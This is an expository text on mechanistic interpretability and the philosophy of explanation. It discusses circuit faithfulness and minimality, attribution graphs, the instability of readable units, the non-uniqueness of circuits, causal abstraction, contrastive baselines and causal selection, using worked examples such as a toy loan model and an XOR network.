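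The circuit also includes heads that lower the right name's score. If we're explaining why the model answered "Mary" in a particular case, we could say that it did so *despite* these heads, as with Applicant One's missing guarantor. The circuit doesn't include any MLPs, although the model can't do the task if we remove every MLP after the first layer.

Knowing the circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict the model's mistakes. Since the model relies on repetition to rule out John, also repeating Mary should make it more likely to answer "John" by mistake. When they added "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model predicted "John" over "Mary" about 23% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

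### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues set three standards for a circuit. Let F(M) be the right name's average lead in the whole model M, and let F(C) be its average lead when only the circuit C works normally. To measure F(C), they "knock out" every head outside the circuit by fixing its output at an average value, and the choice of that value can affect the results.

- **Faithfulness.** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, so the circuit does about as well as the model.
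- **Completeness.** For every set K of components in the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. In words, the circuit and the model should still behave alike after losing the same parts.
- **Minimality.** For every component v in the circuit, there should be some set K of its other components such that |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. In words, v should matter at least once we have removed certain others.

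Wang and colleagues use "complete" in a different sense from the one in which attribution scores add up to the change in output. They introduce it with a network that runs two identical circuits side by side and succeeds if either one does. Each circuit alone is faithful, just as the guarantor alone was enough for Applicant Two's loan. But neither is complete, because if we remove the first circuit, an explanation that cites only that circuit has nothing left, while the network still works because of the second. A complete circuit has to contain both, and minimality allows this because each one matters once the other is removed.

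The 26 heads did well on faithfulness, with a gap of 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's lead. Every head also passed the minimality test, though some barely passed, changing the lead by only about 1%. Completeness was harder to establish because there are too many sets K to test them all. Random sets and whole groups of similar heads produced small gaps, but a search designed to find bad cases produced gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original lead. A circuit can do well on faithfulness and still be incomplete. A simpler circuit that left out several kinds of head had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but was easier to show to be incomplete.

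A surprising experimental result gave one reason to care about completeness. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the right name's lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over copying the name. Completeness requires an explanation of why the model said "Mary" to cite these backups. Yet on an ordinary run the backups mostly don't copy the name to the output, so they resemble the guarantor field in the loan program that never reads it. Halpern's definition of an actual cause excludes such backups by holding them at their actual values. Path-by-path patching also holds the other heads at their actual values when it changes one head, which is why it identified the name movers.

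So the completeness standard is too demanding for explaining one ordinary output, but it is the right standard for someone who plans to disable a behaviour by removing heads, since any backup heads left in place would keep producing the behaviour.

### Four grades of minimality

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four things that people might mean by a minimal circuit. The two strictest, subset-minimal and cardinally minimal, are the same as for sufficient explanations. Their example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components:

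- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = 0

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network's output is the XOR of all six components. Equal values cancel under XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is always x₂. A circuit is faithful here if the XOR of its components equals x₂ for every input.

| Grade | What a faithful circuit must satisfy | Example |
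|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component would break it | {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆} |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component would break it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any components, singly or together, would break it | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | {v₁} |

The full set is only quasi-minimal because we can drop v₆ but not v₁. From {v₁, v₂, v₃} we can't drop v₂ alone, since that leaves x₂ ⊕ x₁, but we can drop v₂ and v₃ together. The circuit {v₂, v₄} computes x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂), which is x₂, and neither component computes x₂ on its own. The weaker grades take fewer tests to reach. A binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit with a number of tests that grows with the logarithm of the network's size, whereas the procedure for local minimality may need a number that grows with the square of that size.

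The sets {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} each reproduce the output perfectly, but neither would if any of its components were removed. They have no components in common, and they use different methods. The first passes x₂ straight through, while the second recovers it from x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₂.

Completeness doesn't help us choose between them, because both circuits are complete. The whole network computes x₂, so if a circuit also computes x₂, the components outside it must cancel to 0. Removing the same parts from the circuit and from the network therefore always has the same effect. We could prefer {v₁} because it is smaller, but we can't choose between {v₂, v₄} and {v₃, v₄} by size, since v₂ and v₃ are exact copies.

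However, neither circuit shows what the output depends on in the intact network. If we intervene there to flip v₃, the output flips, although v₃ is in neither {v₁} nor {v₂, v₄}. Flipping any other component also flips the output, even v₆, which no subset-minimal circuit contains. A faithful circuit shows which parts would be enough *if the others were absent*. That is worth knowing, but in an ordinary run the others are present, and here the output depends on their cancelling out.

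### Attribution graphs

Neurons are often awkward to cite because a single neuron may respond to many unrelated topics. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic replace neurons with units that are easier to interpret. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs. The training penalises having many units active at once, which tends to make each unit more specialised. Most researchers call these units "features", but we already use that word for properties of an input, so we will call them *readable units*.

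When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in a small 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same only about half the time. (They tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.) To study the model's output on a particular prompt, they therefore add an *error term* wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, and they fix the attention patterns at the values they had on that prompt. The adjusted network then gives exactly the same output as the original model.

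An *attribution graph* shows how this adjusted network reaches its output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active readable units, the error terms and the possible outputs. An arrow from unit s to unit t has the weight

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is how active s is and w(s → t) is the strength of its connection to t. If s has an activation of 2 and a connection of strength 0.5, it contributes 1 to the input of t. Because of the fixed attention patterns, these contributions simply add up.

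For example, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In its graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate units that promote the word's first letter, and those units activate others that promote "DAG". Other units represent that the text is in the middle of an acronym.

A full graph may have millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it, keeping the nodes and arrows that most influence the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes, yet the graph explains only a fifth less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows may still remain, so people group similar units before describing the result in words.

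The error terms guarantee that the adjusted network matches the model exactly, so the match is no evidence that the graph is right. Those terms have no incoming arrows, so the graph can't show where their contribution came from. It also leaves out why the model's attention went where it did. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is why the word "National" has hardly any influence in the acronym graph. Better evidence comes from changing a unit's activity in the real model and checking whether other units and the output respond as the graph predicts. The responses were generally in the predicted direction, with some deviations. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of its software for making these graphs, describes them as "(partially)" revealing the steps a model took.

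### Rewording the sentence

If the readable units show why a model gave an output, we might expect a harmless rewording to leave most of them active. Ladner and Althoff tested this on five families of language model in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). They used both transcoders and sparse autoencoders; the latter find readable units by reconstructing the residual stream. For each sentence, they compared the 20 most active units before and after a rewording meant to expose instability. A minor change replaced one word with a synonym from a dictionary database, and a medium change replaced all the content words before the target. For a major change, another language model rephrased the sentence.

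The overlap between the two sets of units is the number they share divided by the number that appear in either set. Averaged over layers, it was between 0.37 and 0.79 after minor changes, or roughly 11 to 18 shared units out of 20. After major changes it was between 0.13 and 0.54, or roughly 5 to 14 shared units. The overlap was lowest in one layer of GPT-2 with a sparse autoencoder, where only about 2 of the 20 units remained after a major change. In one example, a request about growing a pathogen activated units for "culture" in the biological sense. After one word of the request was replaced with a synonym, the dominant units concerned workplace culture, and a safety auditor relying on them would have let the request through.

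Part of this instability comes from the language model. Ladner and Althoff report that the model's next-token prediction changed for 21% of the minor rewordings, and when a prediction changes, its explanation should change too. They also retrained a sparse autoencoder to stay much closer to GPT-2 on reworded sentences, which cut the guaranteed limit on its error by about 90%. Even then, they could prove that only two or three of the top 20 units would stay active. They attribute this to GPT-2 not being very robust.

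The result is evidence against treating the names of a few active units as a stable account of the model's reasons. It doesn't refute an attribution graph for a single prompt, since the graph doesn't cover other sentences.

### Eighty-five perfect circuits

A better replacement network would not by itself produce a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for every explanation that meets the field's usual standards in networks small enough to search thoroughly. The first network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. The researchers trained it to compute XOR, then applied two strategies that are also used on larger models.

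The *where-then-what* strategy is to find a circuit and then work out what it does. Méloux and colleagues isolated and ran every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, and found 85 perfect circuits, meaning ones that computed XOR without error. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations and the gates assigned to the neurons before it. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations.

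One neuron can have several interpretations. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count anything above 0 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only 2 as "on".

The *what-then-where* strategy starts with a possible algorithm and looks for it in the network. For example, we can compute XOR as "one or the other, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues listed 56 such formulas and searched for two of them. To test each candidate match, they replaced an intermediate value in the algorithm with the value it would have on another input, made the corresponding replacement in the network, and checked that the outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches that met their minimality condition, including some for each algorithm.

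This makes 45,702 explanations of one tiny network, and Méloux and colleagues call most of them *incompatible*. By this they mean that the explanations have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Requiring the same goal and simplification excludes harmless differences in how detailed the explanations are.

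Still, explanations that are incompatible in this sense don't always contradict each other. A neuron that adds its inputs can serve as an OR gate or an AND gate, depending on where we set the threshold for counting its output as 1. A network can also run the same algorithm in two places. The explanations contradict each other only if someone claims to have found the only algorithm, or the only place where it runs. The 85 perfect circuits also didn't have to be minimal, and one of them is the whole network, which contains all the others, so the number is less striking than it sounds. But the problem remains for small circuits, and Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest didn't single out one explanation.

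As the network's hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal match, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

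### Groups of neurons in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but we can test every part of a small group of neurons. When the AI company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much of such a group is necessary.

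He used three smaller models and questions that take two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question he picked 12 neurons and gave them the activations they had when the model answered the first step alone. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. He then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, 4 neurons were enough to change the preferred answer in one model, while the others needed 7 and 8. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer.

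These subsets are more like Applicant One's two contrastive explanations, income and history, which show that the approval depended on both, than like the rivals {v₁} and {v₂, v₄}. The effects of Yavuz's neurons were also roughly additive, so when a model only slightly prefers "Scar", any of several different groups can reverse that preference. This fits his finding that separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the model was less confident, but in only 4 of 13 where it was more confident. He chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs another test. He also didn't generate text to check whether the separate subsets changed the model's actual answer.

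### Does matching an algorithm narrow the choice?

Méloux and colleagues' second strategy draws on the theory of *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can pair its variables with parts of the network so that matching interventions have matching effects. For example, the circuit with inputs A₁ to A₄ is a causal abstraction of the small network that implements it. Geiger and colleagues defend causal abstraction as an account of computational explanation in general. On their view, such explanations are causal, and the algorithm's role is to pick out the difference-makers.

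Information about a variable is often spread across many neurons. Researchers therefore apply an *alignment map*, which redescribes a layer's activations along new axes, and then intervene along those axes. The map is usually linear, so the value along each new axis is a weighted sum of neuron activations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some such limit, any algorithm for a task passes the test as an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under assumptions that they consider reasonable. The most important assumption is that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly. A sufficiently complicated map can then, in effect, compute the algorithm that was supposed to be in the network, by recovering the input, working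 out what value the algorithm's variable should have, and choosing an activation that makes the network give the required output.

In their experiments, they found such maps in practice. For the task of completing a sentence with "Mary", they used an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. A complicated map matched this algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model. But on another task, one of the three algorithms they tried never did better than about 50%, probably because their maps weren't powerful enough. The proof also doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn a suitable map from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

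Restricting the map therefore makes the test informative, since it can fail, but doesn't make the answer unique. Méloux and colleagues allowed only groups of the original neurons, with no change of axes, and still found 159 matches. They point out that their test is weaker than full causal abstraction, which would require us to account for every part of the network and justify what we leave out. That stronger requirement would help with the XOR example, where flipping v₃ shows that {v₁} is an incomplete explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary for a valid interpretation but adds that an algorithm either is an abstraction of a network or isn't. This makes it hard to compare explanations that are only partly right, as most are.

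### Living with several explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that anyone who claims to have found the algorithm a network implements needs evidence that rules out other algorithms. Someone may still believe that the network implements one particular algorithm, regardless of what researchers can show.

Méloux and colleagues consider giving up the demand for a single explanation and accepting any that lets us predict and control the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists this kind of pragmatic approach among the field's six main orientations, alongside an ambitious one that seeks complete understanding. Accepting any useful explanation works well when the rivals predict the same result for every intervention we might make. If describing our adding neuron as OR or as AND leads to the same predictions, it doesn't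 matter which we choose. But control is not enough to explain an output, because an intervention can work by activating a pathway that was dormant on the original run. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues raised this problem in 2023. Defenders of the method they criticised replied that its explanations still allowed prediction and manipulation. That may be true, but a dormant pathway didn't produce the output we wanted to explain.

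Another response is to add stricter criteria, most obviously simplicity. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose choosing the most concise explanation among those that are faithful to each part of the model as well as to its overall behaviour. This would remove unnecessary parts, such as the surplus components in many of the 85 perfect circuits, and rule out explanations that reach the right output by the wrong steps. But Gauderis and colleagues accept that an explanation's complexity depends on the user's goals and abilities. Simplicity also cannot decide between two symmetric explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which a symmetry of the model turns one minimal explanation into the other, so any criterion that treats the two alike must leave them tied. The same is true of {v₂, v₄} and {v₃,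 v₄}.

The remaining option is to treat the alternatives as views of one redundant structure. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) think researchers should expect to identify a class of explanations that their evidence can't tell apart, rather than a single true one. They say a search for circuits usually shows the effect of an intervention, "not yet a unique localisation".

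The best evidence for this option comes from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which studied a copying task in five language models. After a sequence such as A B C D, some other words, and then A B C again, the model has to produce D. The researchers varied how common the words were and used an automatic method that removes each connection whose loss hardly changes the output. The 75 circuits they extracted looked different for rare and common words, but circuits extracted from one group of words worked about as well on the others, so the differences may not reflect separate mechanisms. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with equally common words also produced different circuits, so much of the variety came from the search.

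Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models that used different components for two different rules, and the tests distinguished the two. In the language models, the tests could have missed very small effects, and they didn't cover single token positions or readable units. The results also depended on counting only the connections that a circuit includes. When the researchers followed the common practice of keeping every outgoing connection from any component in the circuit, the circuit's accuracy could appear up to 85 percentage points higher.

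For the copying task, then, we can cite the shared core and treat the other connections as interchangeable. When two routes can each produce the output, as in Wang and colleagues' example of parallel circuits, we can cite both and say that either would do. This doesn't work for the XOR network. Its three separate circuits, {v₁}, {v₂, v₄} and {v₃, v₅}, each compute x₂, but if we remove any one of them, the other two cancel and the output is always 0. A correct explanation therefore has to cite all three and describe how they combine.

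Redundancy also doesn't explain why we can interpret one neuron as either of two different gates. In that case, we can sometimes avoid choosing between them by describing the neuron more accurately, as adding its inputs. This description is true under both interpretations and shows why each of them works.

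## How does the answer change with what the output is compared to?

Attribution scores and circuit tests both replace some of a network's actual values with substitutes. As we have seen, the choice of substitutes can affect the results. It also determines what we are comparing the actual output to, and many why-questions have no definite answer until we know what the comparison is.

### Why did Adam eat the apple?

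"Why did Adam eat the apple?" could be at least three questions, as van Fraassen (1980) points out in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, following unpublished work by Bengt Hannson. We may want to know why Adam, rather than someone else, ate the apple, why he ate the apple rather than another fruit, or why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers the last question but not the one about fruit, since a pear would have fed him just as well. Van Fraassen calls the alternatives in a question its *contrast class*. People seldom state the contrast class because it is usually obvious from the conversation.

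Changing the contrast class can leave a question with no answer. Paresis develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a few of them. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis when his brothers don't, we can answer that he had untreated syphilis. But if every member of his country club also had untreated syphilis, we can't say why he got paresis and the others didn't.

The truth of a causal claim can also depend on the comparison. Hitchcock's *Contrastive Explanation* (2012) mentions the claim that Susan was arrested because she stole the bicycle. If the police would have arrested her for stealing anything, the claim is true when we compare stealing the bicycle with buying it, but not when we compare it with stealing a pair of skis. In *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims*, Hitchcock traces the study of such claims to a 1977 paper by Fred Dretske and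 is amazed that this literature had almost no contact with the one on why-questions.

In 2005, Jonathan Schaffer went further and argued, in a passage that Weber and De Bal quote, that causation itself relates four things: "c rather than C* causes e rather than E*", where C* and E* are alternatives to the cause and the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* lists two simpler views, which add alternatives only to the cause or only to the effect, and notes that most philosophers assume causation has two terms. We don't need to settle this to explain a model's output. An intervention always sets a variable to a particular value, so we have to choose the alternative anyway.

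### Which difference explains?

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton proposes that we explain a contrast by finding a cause of the actual outcome that has no counterpart in the case we are comparing it with. His example is David Lewis's decision to go to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. An invitation from Monash explains this only if Oxford didn't invite him too.

Lewis had suggested a different test: cite a cause of the actual outcome that would not have been a cause of the alternative. The loan model shows why Lipton rejects it. Suppose Applicant One, who has sufficient income, a clean credit history and no guarantor, asks why the model approved this application and not that of a neighbour with the same income but a bad credit history. Applicant One's income passes Lewis's test because it helped to cause this approval and would not have helped to cause the neighbour's. But it can't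 explain the difference, because the neighbour had enough income as well. Lipton's condition rules out income and leaves credit history as the explanation.

A well-chosen contrast reduces the number of causes an explanation must cite. Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke. A complete list of the conditions that led to the smoke would be of little use to the owner, because the car needs many of them to run at all, and removing one might just stop the engine. If the owner asks instead why the car is smoking rather than running normally, the explanation can omit all these shared conditions, including any the owner has never heard of. A full trace of a network's computation has the same problem as the complete list, and a contrast helps in the same way.

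A neighbour is an odd contrast, since the model could have approved both applications. Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, argues that such questions are really about two incompatible outcomes for one case. The mother is asking why her eldest son isn't healthy *like his brothers*. Lipton partly agrees, and treats the other person as a stand-in for a way things might have gone. On this reading, Applicant One wants to know what the model would have done if the form had contained some or all of the neighbour's entries, which we can find out by running the model on those entries.

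### A reference applicant as the contrast

A *baseline* is the reference input, or the distribution of inputs, that supplies values for absent features. The Shapley scores we calculated earlier for Applicant One drew these values at random. We can instead take them all from one reference applicant. The scores then divide up the difference between Applicant One's output and the reference applicant's, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0:

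| Reference applicant (I, H, G) | Reference output | Income | History | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | decline | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | decline | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0) | decline | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | approve | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the two forms differ only in income, so income gets all the credit, and in the next row history gets it all for the same reason. Compared with someone who has neither, Applicant One needs both income and history to be approved, so whichever we add last turns the refusal into an approval. Each comes last in half of the possible orders, so they share the credit equally.

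The last row compares Applicant One with Applicant Two, who has all three features. The zeros mean that both applicants have the income and history features, and that taking away Applicant Two's guarantor would make no difference. They don't mean that income and history were irrelevant to the approval.

Every row is correct, but the rows answer different questions, so the method could look unreliable to someone who didn't see the left-hand column. In Schaffer's terms, the top row means that having sufficient rather than insufficient income caused an approval rather than a refusal. The baseline supplies the alternatives to both the cause and the effect.

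Ylikoski discusses Germund Hesslow's list of where people get their contrasts, which includes what is statistically normal, how things were at an earlier time, what a theory treats as the ideal case, what someone expected and what ought to have happened. A lender could turn most of these into a baseline, such as a typical applicant or the same applicant's form from last year. Ylikoski adds that the person asking chooses the question but doesn't get to decide whether an answer is adequate. Someone who wants a comparison with last year's form can't decide that income made the difference if it hasn't changed.

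### Masked pixels and patched components

In image classification, the value used to mask pixels is part of what the output is compared to. If we mask pixels by painting them black, the black spots on a ladybug look the same whether we mask them or not, so this test can't show that the classifier needed them. If we mask with white instead, the spots could turn out to be essential, but we couldn't test any white pixels in the background.

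The same choice arises when researchers replace activations inside a network. *Zero ablation* sets a component's activation to 0, *mean ablation* sets it to its average over some set of inputs, and *resample ablation* gives it the value it had on another input. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) also describes *optimal ablation*, which uses learned constants, and evaluates a circuit only under a specified one of these ablations.

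Two tiny networks show how far the results can diverge. In one, a component always has the value 1, and the output equals that value. In the other, a component is 1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the rest, and the output is the square of its value. Both networks therefore always output 1. Here is what happens when we replace the component:

| Component | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
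|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | output falls to 0 | no change | no change |
| Alternating | output falls to 0 | output falls to 0 | no change |

A search using zeros would include either component in a circuit, while a search using resampled values would leave both out. Both results are correct. The model's output depends on the alternating component's value being 1 or −1 rather than 0, but not on which of the two it is.

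*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) gives exact formulas for the effects of removing or patching a component that adds to a score deciding between two answers. Let α be the component's activation on the current input and β its weight in the score. Removing the component changes the score by −βα. Patching in its activation from another input changes the score by βδ, where δ is the new activation minus the current one. Neither change limits the size of the other. For example, suppose the answer changes if the score rises by more than 1, and the component currently contributes −1/2. Removing it raises the score by only 1/2, so the component seems dispensable. If it contributes +1 on another input, patching in its activation from that input raises the score by 3/2 and changes the answer.

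Hadad and colleagues measured how much this matters in four image classifiers. They searched for circuits using either zeros or means for the components outside the circuit. Then they used a verification program to check whether each circuit would still match the network, within a set tolerance, if those outside components took any of the values they could have over a continuous range of inputs. Many circuits failed:

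| Images | Circuits found with zeros that passed | Circuits found with means that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| Small photographs | 46.4% | 33.3% |
| Traffic signs | 38.0% | 40.5% |
| Runway images | 57.1% | 63.3% |

When Hadad and colleagues applied this check at every step of the search, all the circuits passed. For the digits, these circuits had 17.0 neurons on average, compared with 20.0 for the circuits found with zeros and 19.2 for those found with means, so the three searches did not consistently find the same neurons. The stricter search took about 12 minutes per circuit for the digits and 90 minutes for the photographs, while the others took less than a second.

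Verification on this scale isn't yet possible for large language models, but there is related evidence. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched GPT-2 small for the circuit that completes a range of years with a later year. They found many different circuits when they varied the type of patching together with several other settings, so the experiment doesn't show how much the patching contributed. Their definition of a component's importance explicitly depends on the altered input that supplies the replacement activation, and they conclude that importance is "not a fixed property of the component".

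Some findings hold when the substitute changes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied circuits of attention heads and MLPs for six tasks in five language models. With one of their two search methods, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task hardly more than removing another task's circuit did. They used zero ablation, and their conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation.

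### Are some baselines wrong?

Excluding inputs and activations that the model never encounters might narrow the choice of comparison. Hadad and colleagues report that critics object to zero ablation because a network may never have had the resulting activations during training. A component can therefore seem important only because setting it to zero disrupts everything that comes after it. This is a good reason to avoid zeros when explaining an ordinary output. Someone who asks why a model answered "Mary" usually wants to know why it didn't answer "John", not why it didn't break down.

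But the argument doesn't establish a single correct baseline. A lender might see any of our four reference applicants in an ordinary week, and using each as the baseline gives a different set of scores.

A realistic baseline doesn't guarantee a realistic comparison. If two inputs differ in several ways, calculating the scores involves inputs that mix their features, so a medical model's scores can depend on its outputs for pregnant men. Likewise, patching one attention head with its output from another sentence can put the network in a state that no sentence would produce. To prove that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, Hadad and colleagues assume that any mixture of two possible sets of activations is also possible, which may not be true of real networks.

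Sometimes the unrealistic value is the right one to use. A deleted attention head adds nothing to the residual stream, so an engineer who plans to delete one should test the network with that head's output set to zero. The engineer needs to know if this puts the network in a strange state.

### Does averaging remove the choice?

A common response is to average over many baselines instead of choosing one. Our original scores for Applicant One did this, giving income and history 7/24 each and the missing guarantor −5/24. Because Shapley scores are linear, these numbers are simply averages over the eight possible reference applicants. We have already seen four of them, and these are the others:

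| Reference applicant (I, H, G) | Reference output | Income | History | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | approve | 1/3 | 1/3 | −2/3 |
| (0, 1, 1) | approve | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| (1, 0, 1) | approve | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | approve | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Income's eight scores add up to 7/3, so their average is 7/24. But no single comparison gives income that score, and averaging requires us to choose weights for the comparisons instead of choosing a baseline. The average depends on those weights. If we average only over the three applicants the model declined, income and history get 1/2 each and the guarantor gets 0. If we average only over the five it approved, income and history get 1/6 each and the guarantor gets −1/3.

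This also helps with the earlier dispute about whether the missing guarantor should have a score. Its negative score comes entirely from comparisons with people who had a guarantor and also got a loan. Applicant One may well want to know about those people, but they aren't in the contrast class if the question is why the model approved this application when it declined others. For that question, the missing guarantor's score should be zero.

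The same problem arises inside networks. Méloux and colleagues describe the usual target of a circuit search as a component's average importance over a distribution of original and altered inputs, so changing the distribution can change the answer. The answer also depends on what we average. Mean ablation averages the activations and then runs the network, but we could also run the network with many resampled activations and average the effects. For the alternating component, mean ablation lowers the output to 0, while resampling has no effect on average.

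Ylikoski's account suggests a better way to handle several contrasts. He treats a question with a large contrast class as a cluster of simpler questions, one for each alternative, and merges them only when the same answer works for more than one. We can then look for what holds in every comparison. In our eight comparisons, income and history never have a negative score, and the missing guarantor never has a positive one. So, without choosing a reference applicant or a set of weights, we can tell Applicant One that the income and history could only have helped and that lacking a guarantor could only have hurt. The verified circuits of Hadad and colleagues are similar because they must match the network for a whole range of substitute values, so they depend on the range but not on any particular value within it.

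### When the two cases differ in several ways

Once we choose what to compare an output to, the thing to explain is the difference between the two outputs. This rules out every feature that has the same value in both cases. If only one feature is left, as when Applicant One and the reference applicant differ only in income, that feature is the explanation.

Usually the two cases differ in several ways, and Lipton lists this among the problems his account leaves open. Income and history each meet his condition when we compare Applicant One with someone who has no income, history or guarantor, so we could cite either one alone. But "because you had sufficient income" would falsely suggest that the other person needed only a better income to get the loan.

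The result depends on the direction of the test. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish *noising*, which puts a value from the altered run into the original run, from *denoising*, which puts an original value into the altered run. If we put the reference applicant's income into Applicant One's form, the model declines the application, so the income was necessary for approval. If we put Applicant One's income into the reference applicant's form, the model still declines it, so the income wasn't sufficient. Shapley's formula averages these two results and gives income 1/2. The contrast is the same in all three cases, so choosing a contrast doesn't determine whether to report one result, both or their average.

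Two methods can divide the credit differently even with the same baseline, as integrated gradients and Shapley's method did for the smaller of two numbers. Li and Subramani found a much larger disagreement in language models between two methods that scored components using the same pairs of original and altered inputs. For the same task, the two methods' circuits shared on average only 23% of their combined components. With one of the methods, circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Both methods use shortcuts instead of patching every component separately, so some of the disagreement may come from approximation errors, but using the same contrast was clearly not enough to make them select the same components.

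## Why do people single out some causes and leave out others?

Even after we choose what to compare an outcome with, several causes usually remain, and people seldom mention them all. If a dropped cigarette starts a forest fire, they say the cigarette caused it, although the fire also needed oxygen and dry wood. Philosophers use the term *causal selection* for singling out one or a few of the relevant causes and treating the rest as background.

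In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill thought people choose capriciously among the conditions of an event, with no "scientific ground" for calling one of them the cause. David Lewis noted in 1973 that we may pick causes because they are unusual, or under human control, or good or bad, or just because we want to talk about them. Lewis wanted to know what makes something a cause at all, and he wrote that he had "nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination," in a passage that Bebb and Beebee quote in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*.

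But people choose causes too consistently to be choosing on a whim. Franklin-Hall's *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy* gives the example of a brick that breaks a window. The window would have survived if no one had thrown the brick or if a wall had been in the way, yet people usually cite the throw and not the absence of a wall.

### Rule-breakers and long shots

In a well-known story, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down a message. The shortage depended on both of them taking pens, but people tend to agree that the professor caused the problem and disagree that the assistant did. Psychologists have repeated this result many times, and Bebb and Beebee call it one of the most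 robust in experimental philosophy.

An obvious explanation is that people want to blame the professor. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, tested cases where judgments of blame and causation might differ. In one of four stories, Billy and Suzy walk into a room and set off a motion detector. Some participants read that Billy was supposed to be there, and others that he wasn't. Some read that the detector needed two people to set it off, and others that one was enough. Each participant read one version of one story and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that Billy caused the outcome. A further experiment used unlikely events instead of broken rules. Not counting people who misremembered the story, the first experiment had 426 participants and the other had 370.

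| Average rating of the cause | Outcome needed both causes | Either cause was enough |
|---|---|---|
| Billy broke a rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Billy kept to the rules | 3.37 | 4.18 |
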